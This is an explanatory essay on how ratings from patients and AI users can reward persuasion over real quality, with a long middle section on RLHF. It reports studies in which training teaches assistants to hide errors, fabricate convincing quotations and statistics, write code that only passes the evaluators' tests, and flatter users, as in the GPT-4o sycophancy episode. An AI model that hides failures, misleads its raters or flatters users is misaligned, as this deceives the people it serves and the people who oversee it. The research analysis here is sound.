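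One possible explanation is that some people are generous in all their answers, rating their doctors highly and describing their own health as good when it isn't. Among people who report the same health, the more satisfied would then tend to be sicker than they say, and more of them would die whatever their doctors did. This would not explain why only women showed the pattern, but it is enough to cast doubt on the claim that pleasing patients kills them.

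Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided the problem by using data on care and ratings from almost entirely different patients of the same doctors. They used insurance claims to work out how often the patients of each of 100,743 primary care doctors received eight low-value services, such as a brain scan for an uncomplicated headache, and took the ratings from a separate survey. Doctors whose patients received a great deal of low-value care got practically the same ratings as doctors whose patients received little. When the doctors were split into ten equal groups by how much of this care their patients received, the ratings of any two groups differed by at most 0.06 points out of ten on nearly every question. The exception was time in the waiting room, which patients of the doctors in the group with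 the most low-value care scored almost half a point lower.

This suggests that doctors needn't order pointless scans to keep their scores up, but the scores can't be used to identify doctors who do. In the earlier model, h and f are about equal for this quality, so approval carries almost no information about it, whereas patients know how long they waited.

Ratings are a better guide to some other qualities. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* found that better patient experience was associated with fewer readmissions and infections, in line with earlier work in the United States and Canada. The data could not show why, but patients may notice a rushed discharge or a nurse who skips washing her hands. If they do, their approval is some evidence about discharge and hygiene.

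Dental patients in Zurich had much less information for judging their care. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man in his twenties to 180 dentists with the same x-ray each time. He had shallow decay that had not gone through the enamel, which Swiss guidelines advise against filling. Four dentists who helped with the study had each examined him and agreed that he needed no treatment. Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Some recommended as many as six, and together the estimates covered 13 different teeth. The average estimate was 535 Swiss francs.

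Dentists who recommended fillings had an average wait of 6.2 working days for an appointment, compared with 9.8 for the rest. This suggests that some recommended treatment because they had free appointments, though others may have misread the x-ray. There was only one patient, so the 28% figure applies to his case, not to dentistry in general.

### What professions and the law add

The Zurich patient could have asked for a second opinion. If he had picked two of these dentists at random, both would have recommended a filling about 8% of the time, and they would have disagreed about 40% of the time. If they disagreed, he would have known that one of them was wrong, but not which one. Consulting three dentists and following the majority would have reduced his chance of bad advice from 28% to about 19%.

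Second opinions work only if experts make their mistakes independently. Before the Houston trial, three surgeons might all have recommended arthroscopy to a patient with a sore knee, because they had all learned from the same uncontrolled studies. Second opinions protect a client better against a careless or greedy expert than against an error the whole profession shares.

The prospect of a second opinion made little difference in Zurich. On half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his x-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. The dentists he told recommended fillings in 27% of cases, and the others in 29%. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with experiments in Chinese hospitals, where doctors earned money from the drugs they prescribed. Test patients there complained of flu-like symptoms, and when they showed that they knew about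 the misuse of antibiotics, the share who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39%. What those patients knew applies to anyone with flu, but a dental patient would have to be able to read his own x-ray to challenge a dentist about a shadow on it.

A second opinion therefore has to come from somebody about as expert as the first adviser. The researchers also relied on comparable expertise when they used guidelines and four reference dentists to define overtreatment. If an AI system outperforms every human specialist, there may be nobody qualified to check its advice, and another system built the same way might repeat the first one's mistakes.

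Separating diagnosis from sale is easier to enforce, because an inspector can find out who pays whom without knowing any medicine. A dentist who can't earn anything from filling a patient's teeth has no financial reason to find a cavity, even when she has few appointments. Gottschalk and colleagues describe another experiment, by Lu (2014), in which doctors in Chinese hospitals prescribed more expensive drugs to insured patients than to uninsured ones, but only when the doctors got a share of the sale. However, separation only removes a financial motive. An honest examiner can still misread an x-ray, and the patient is no more able to detect the mistake than before.

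Audits of outcomes can catch honest mistakes as well as greed. An auditor who cannot operate can still count how many patients died or came back after surgery. She then has to adjust for some hospitals taking sicker patients, and the result depends a good deal on how she does it. A review of such audits, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, found the evidence inconsistent. Some studies correctly identified poor hospitals, while others missed them or wrongly flagged good ones. The review also repeats one writer's sardonic remark that a hospital might calculate its death rate in several ways and publish the most flattering.

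Auditors often follow up a high death rate by having other doctors read the case notes, which again requires the carer's level of expertise. The review warns that reviewers who know they are visiting a hospital with a high death rate may look harder for faults. An audit also depends on somebody recording the outcome. A count of toothaches would not have revealed the Zurich patient's unnecessary fillings, because such fillings seldom cause toothache at the time.

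The law adds fiduciary duties, which require people such as trustees and lawyers to act in the interest of someone who depends on their judgement. Courts also expect professionals to show reasonable skill. To decide whether a professional has done so, a judge usually needs others in the same field to testify about what a competent colleague would have done, so the rule depends on how well those witnesses can judge the work. A court would have trouble finding a suitable witness if an AI system had done the work better than any human could.

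Loyalty is easier to police than skill, partly because the law often bans conflicts of interest outright, so courts don't have to judge how someone behaved in one. In English law, for example, a trustee generally may not buy a house from the trust he manages unless the beneficiaries or a court agree, even if he offers a fair price. He knows more about the house than the beneficiaries do, and they might never find out if he underpaid. A judge can apply the rule without knowing what the house was worth.

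## Human ratings as the response in AI training

Basic RLHF has no counterpart to this rule. It can correct only what its raters can judge, and how much it corrects also depends on how it turns their choices into changes in the model.

### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that later developers built on. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. They used a screening test to choose 40 contractors and collected prompts, most of which customers had typed into an OpenAI website. The contractors first wrote good answers to some of the prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst.

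A ranking is a set of choices between pairs. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to language models. If r(A) is the score that the reward model gives to answer A, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

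If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 95% if A scores three points higher. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When a rater picks B although A had the higher score, the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns which answer raters prefer, but not whether either is good. If both answers are wrong, the preferred one still gets the higher score. The formula also allows for inconsistent raters, and their random mistakes average out over enough choices, but mistakes that raters share do not. If three in four raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one, the reward model will learn to score the fluent answer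 about 1.1 points higher, however many ratings the developer collects.

In the last stage, developers train the model on new prompts to write answers that score highly. They usually maximise

average score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The penalty is there because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those that raters have seen. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the score as at best a proxy for what developers want, which is why pushing it too high can make the answers worse. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation, but they are still learning from the same choices.

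Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this last stage and no new human ratings. The contractors preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the trained model was over a hundred times smaller. The trained models were also more accurate on some tasks. When an answer was supposed to rely only on a text supplied with the request, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can check such answers against the text, which may be why their preferences improved accuracy here.

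### What kind of response a rating is

A rater who picks the better of two answers is being asked for a verdict. The paired format gives her part of what a sound verdict needs, because she can see an alternative, whereas the man with the sore knee never found out how he would have done by resting. But she usually chooses before anyone has acted on either answer, so she doesn't know how they would turn out. This hardly matters for a summary of a text she has read. But if the question is how to store customers' passwords and she isn't a programmer, she can only say which answer she would be more inclined to follow. Her choice then expresses acceptance, but the formula treats it exactly like an informed verdict.

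The rater's condition also cannot show whether the answer worked, because she had no problem of her own for it to solve.

The hired rater stands in for the user who had the problem and typed the request, much as a relative fills in a questionnaire for someone with dementia, but she has never met him and has to guess from a few lines what he wanted. In other ways she is better placed to judge the answer. She doesn't rely on the system, so she has no reason to tolerate a mediocre answer or be polite about it. Her employer can give her instructions and more time, or hire a doctor to rate medical answers. The user knows what he wanted and may later learn whether the advice worked, but a thumbs-up he gives right after reading cannot reflect whether it did.

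Developers have not always been clear about what they want from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles. A rater can extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, and the designers may then overrule her whenever they disagree. She can provide evidence about facts or public opinion. Or she can have authority, as a member of a representative group entitled to decide how the system should behave. OpenAI's 2022 project mainly used the first model. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project from the same year, Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, an approach Coyne classes under the evidence model.

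None of these roles requires the rater to report whether the answer served the user. Coyne also notes that typical instructions, such as "check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless", leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He thinks this may partly explain why they often disagree.

Human raters often disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that raters comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, rising to about 95% after they discussed the cases. Using the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers modestly, from 72% to 77%, but additional raters may share the first rater's mistakes, just as a second dentist may share the first's.

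Agreement between raters would not show that their ratings capture what matters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first attempts to apply the method to language models, warned against using the same people to train a model and to evaluate it. A good result then shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people. The paper added that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks in how people label.

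### Raters who see part of the work

A rater may understand an answer without knowing how the system produced it. For example, an assistant that searches the web may show her its reply but not the pages it drew on. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what RLHF does under partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what the AI did or caused.

In their model, each possible course of events has a true value G. The rater sees only a trace of it, such as a log file. She estimates the value by averaging G over the courses of events that could have left that trace, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She then chooses between two traces according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of the true values. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so the score it learns is G_obs, the value the work appears to have. Training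 then favours whatever behaviour looks best on average.

Lang and colleagues define two ways RLHF can go wrong. The overestimation error of a course of events is the amount by which the rater overrates it, and the underestimation error is the amount by which she underrates it. A system shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best possible behaviour, its average overestimation error is higher and its work looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if, by the same comparison, its average underestimation error is lower but its work has less true value. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the rater always sees the same thing when the same events occur, and RLHF chooses behaviour that isn't truly the best over behaviour that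 is, the result must show at least one of these faults.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and may now try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for computing. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it down to −4. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. The user dislikes hidden failures, so failing this way brings the total to −5. The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

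Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees nothing about CUDA thinks the two explanations are equally likely. An open attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows everything. A silent attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. But when it fails, the rater gives the log the average of −5 and 1, which is −2, so the silent attempt appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, more than the open attempt. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation, even though nobody meant to reward it.

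A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If she were more than five-sixths sure that a log that didn't mention CUDA concealed a failure, she would rate it below one that openly reported the failure, so hiding errors would no longer raise the rating. But suspicion creates another problem when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose it succeeds one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure.

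| What the assistant does next | True value, even odds | Apparent value, even odds | True value, poor odds and suspicious rater | Apparent value, poor odds and suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the second case the assistant should stop, since an attempt will probably fail. But stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, so the suspicious rater marks it down to −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make an attempt that isn't worth making and leave the errors visible, because that looks least bad to the rater, a problem called overjustification. A doctor is under similar pressure if her patients suspect neglect whenever she sends them home without a test.

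True and apparent value would be the same if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. She could then rate the assistant correctly without looking at the log, but Lang and colleagues say this is unrealistic.

### When ratings cannot settle the goal

A developer who knew what raters believe could try to correct for those beliefs. For example, if she knew that they consider a silent log equally likely to mean success or failure, she could try to infer the values behind their ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this is possible only in some cases.

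The table B represents the rater's beliefs by giving the probability of each course of events for each trace, and G lists the value of each course of events. The developer can learn B·G, the average value of each trace, from the ratings, up to a constant. If a change D to the values averages out to zero for every trace, so that B·D = 0, then G and G + D produce exactly the same ratings, however many the developer collects. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that can come from giving each state of the system its own value.

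The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off. Both kinds of success are worth 11, so a rater who thinks them equally likely gives that log 11. She would also give it 11 if success were worth 1 with messages on and 21 with them off. With those values and even odds of success, an attempt would be worth −1.5 with messages on and 8 with them off. A developer who had corrected perfectly for the rater's beliefs could therefore still train the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues got this result when they simulated the corrected method on the even-odds case.

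Their other example leaves no ambiguity. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so silence means either that it worked or that the assistant never tried. But the ratings of the other logs determine the value of every step involved in not trying. The developer can therefore calculate the value of not trying and, since she knows the average for a silent log, the value of a quiet success. In the CUDA example, no other log lets her learn the value of either kind of success separately.

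Ratings therefore cannot determine the goal when two outcomes always look the same to the rater and her other ratings don't establish the value of either. The corrected method found the best action in three of the four cases that Lang and colleagues simulated, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also show that, where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In practice, a developer would have to know those beliefs, which vary from person to person, and real people don't calculate averages over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues mention the alternative of combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from raters who see everything.

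### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each puzzle had an average of 34 tests.

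For the passages, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

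They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate answers about the passages, and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the code. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could consult the passage or run the program, and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

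| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Training raised the false positive rate, which corresponds to f in the earlier model of approval, by 18 to 24 points.

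Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain this. The outputs had changed. Before training, the model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence or switched answers partway through an argument. After training, it fabricated more plausible quotations and statistics and argued consistently for one answer. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests.

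### What the reward model could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had meant to build on this experiment, but they noticed something odd when they reran the code. On the passages, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They published what they found in 2026 as ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

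During training, the code cut each passage off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and his co-authors gave the full and shortened passages to another language model, GPT-4o, and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

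The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators struggled to read.

They then repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

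To separate the causes, they removed the story but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain had depended on the story. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original code. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must explain that difference, but they could not afford the runs to find out which.

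Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. They dispute that ordinary training on hired raters' judgements produced the misleading behaviour in Wen and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues reply that the limits were part of the design, because real raters are also short of time and information. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these limits, and that a developer who found them in a working system would treat them as bugs.

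Neither study settles how often standard RLHF misleads people. The evaluators in the first study did accept more wrong answers, and the re-examination does not change that. But the models they judged came from training that could hardly reward correct answers, so the size of the effect tells us little about training without that problem. The re-examination covered only one of the three setups. It left out the one in which errors rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, where the reward model also had not seen the story. It also did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes mistakes, and nobody has measured whether people would catch them more or less easily.

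In both studies, though, the result depends on whether the judge can see what makes an answer true. If the judge can't, training rewards whatever persuades instead of the truth. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than before. On the passages, the models' arguments became less convincing, because the training had not rewarded them, and evaluators more often said they were unsure.

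A developer can give the judge a short story to read. But giving raters the material is not enough when none of them could check the facts on which the judgment depends, as when a system more capable than its raters produces a long piece of research. Raters would then normally judge without those facts, as happened in this experiment because of a bug, unless some method of helping them changes that.

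### Where human ratings remain

Developers now rely on ratings for a smaller part of training than they did in 2022. Lambert describes three main stages that turn a raw model into a finished one. The first teaches the model to follow instructions by example. RLHF, which trains the model on preferences, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define. In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that made this approach popular, learned to reason mainly from such checks. Its developers used preference-based reward models only at the end, to refine its general behaviour. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models with verifiable rewards and merging their skills into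 one model.

The result of a check of this kind does not depend on whether anyone likes the answer, just as the physiotherapist's test of the thigh muscle does not depend on what the patient thinks of his exercises. The check avoids the problem of raters being persuaded by wrong answers, but it works only on tasks where a program can tell whether the work succeeded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between preference-based reward models, which work on almost any request but can be opaque, and verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a computer can check.

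AI systems now also do much of the rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that AI feedback replaces human preference labels because people cannot supply enough of them. Coyne writes that AI feedback also costs much less than human feedback and, in early studies, did about as well or better on benchmarks. In one common version, people write general principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better.

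A more detailed version uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends training to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to mention a drug's main side effects. An AI judge can apply that criterion only if it can identify those side effects, and it can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

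This leaves human raters mainly with requests whose results a program cannot check, and replies to these have two kinds of quality. Most raters can judge as well as anyone whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation sounds warm. Whether its advice would help him is closer to a credence quality, but raters judge both at once when they choose between two replies. Coyne recommends that developers ask about each quality separately and pick raters suited to judging it. Experts could then judge the advice while a representative group judges the tone, so a reply's warmth would no longer earn it credit for advice that its raters could not assess.

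## What users approve of and what serves them

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a chatbot gave good advice or was merely warm. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because it tended to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy.

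### The version that users preferred

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by people, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the ratings contributed.

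*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of a ChatGPT update and let some users try the best few. Users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Both results show acceptance, which a flattering adviser can also win. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use it more. But returning often doesn't show that users are doing well.

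Before OpenAI released HH, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. They found it too eager to keep conversations going and its praise over the top. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. With only the team's impression to weigh against favourable numbers, OpenAI relied on the numbers and released HH.

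The HH update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and the most vocal complained immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

Users' responses had helped cause the fault, and within a weekend they also exposed it. The person who asked about the soggy cereal already knew the answer and was testing ChatGPT. Someone relying on ChatGPT to judge their own business plan could not have told the same reply from an honest one.

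In response to the complaints, OpenAI also removed only the most conspicuous flattery. It went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often flattery was to blame. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less, and Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

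After the April episode, OpenAI made sycophancy tests part of its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users liked the new version, and to giving more weight to the judgement of hands-on testers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it won't help with a false answer that leaves the user satisfied for good.

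### Whether people like the flattery itself

Since the update changed several things at once, its popularity doesn't prove that users liked being flattered. Experiments can better isolate the effect of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people about hypothetical quarrels. Sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of the reply by 0.63 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.82. They also raised people's confidence that they were in the right by 2.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. Some of these people may have been in the right, but a reply that takes their side regardless doesn't help them find out.

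*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary knowledge questions. In another test, a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the uninstructed one with 60%, the mildly agreeable one with 45% and the strongly agreeable one with 9%.

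Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of five for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the uninstructed version. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than any of the others. The two flattering versions did no better than the uninstructed one, perhaps because it was already agreeable. In tests of whether a model echoes the user's opinions, the uninstructed version did so 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

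This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the conversations were about matters of opinion and participants had little chance to notice which version was more accurate. The instructions also affected tone, and people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails hardly differed between versions. But an AI system graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

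Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each model, for nine comparisons in total. In all nine, a model trained only to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. None of these models learned from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's account of what went wrong. But a developer who stopped using ratings would probably still have a sycophantic model. Raters who don't mind flattery can also do harm by failing to correct the sycophancy a model has already learned.

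### Conversations that could mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. In their terms, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes his beliefs less accurate, replaces his value judgements with ones that aren't his own, or leads him to act against his values. A transcript seldom shows this directly, because it doesn't include what happened next or what the user cares about, so the researchers measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They compare this to a doctor who controls both a patient's treatment and much of what he understands about it, and who could therefore easily mislead him even if she never does.

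One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from none to severe. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counts as mild potential to distort beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For value judgements, the scale runs from occasionally asking Claude's opinion to trusting only Claude on moral questions. For actions, it runs from asking whether to send a message now to handing over decisions in many areas of life.

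Severe cases were rare. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting beliefs.

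Claude most often agreed with something false that the user already suspected, most commonly about what somebody else thought or felt, and seldom invented the belief itself. The user then built on that agreement with a larger claim, which Claude also confirmed. For value judgements and actions, users typically asked Claude for a verdict or a script, and it supplied one, telling people that their partners were "toxic" or writing their romantic messages word for word.

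To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They also looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief, or had acted on a judgement or script that was not really their own.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential in ordinary use | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where the distortion seemed to have happened |
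|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The rates of severe cases come from the unrated sample, as Anthropic summarises them.

Users can correct their approval after acting on the help they received. For example, a man sends his former girlfriend a message that Claude wrote, and she blocks him. He rereads it, thinks it doesn't sound like him, and comes back to say that he should have trusted his own intuition. His rating comes too late to change that message, but it contains useful information about the help.

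A man who has come to believe that his colleagues are spying on him has no such moment. He judges the conversation by whether it told him the truth, and he relies on the belief it strengthened to decide that. The dental patient in Zurich couldn't read his x-ray, but the dentist's advice hadn't made him any worse at reading it. In this man's case, the help has damaged the judgement he needs to rate it. In the earlier model, the help raises f, his chance of approving when it hasn't served him. Bad consequences may not change his mind either. In a group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble, and most of them went on believing.

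The difference in approval comes partly from how the researchers found the cases. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. They recognised adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which already express approval. The researchers would miss a user who quietly stopped believing and never returned, so the ratings can't show how often people eventually realise that a belief is false. Still, some of the people whom Claude misled most were pleased with their conversations, and a developer who trained on their thumbs-up ratings would be rewarding the conversations that misled them.

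Users also choose which conversations to rate, probably mostly those that went very well or very badly. Each rating in this analysis applied to the whole conversation, so a user may have given a thumbs-up to thank Claude for its patience, and nobody knows how he would have rated a more sceptical reply. Approval was higher across all topics, so topic alone does not explain the difference. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample during the year, but this may only reflect a change in who was rating.

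The automatic grader came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but this is less impressive on a scale with only four levels. Small errors can also distort the measured rates of rare cases. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

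They also tested whether a reward model would give high scores to the same kind of conversations that users rated highly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to select the highest-scoring answers. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so the reward model did not show the preference for them that users' thumbs-up ratings suggested, but it did little to reduce them either.

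One of the test conversations shows how far potential harm can be from actual harm. A tired user asks the assistant to decide what he should do. It is one in the afternoon, he hasn't eaten, and his report is unfinished. Both replies tell him to eat first. The reward model gave 0.84 to the reply that simply issued instructions and −0.14 to the one that handed the decision back to him, and many people would have the same preference.

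### When the user pushes back

A later study by Anthropic measured sycophancy without using ratings. It drew on conversations with about 639,000 people in March and April 2026 and selected those in which someone wanted personal guidance. An AI classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under challenge, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then included relationship guidance in the training data for its next models, and the rate for relationships halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Sycophancy also fell in other areas, so developers can reduce it without waiting for users to complain.

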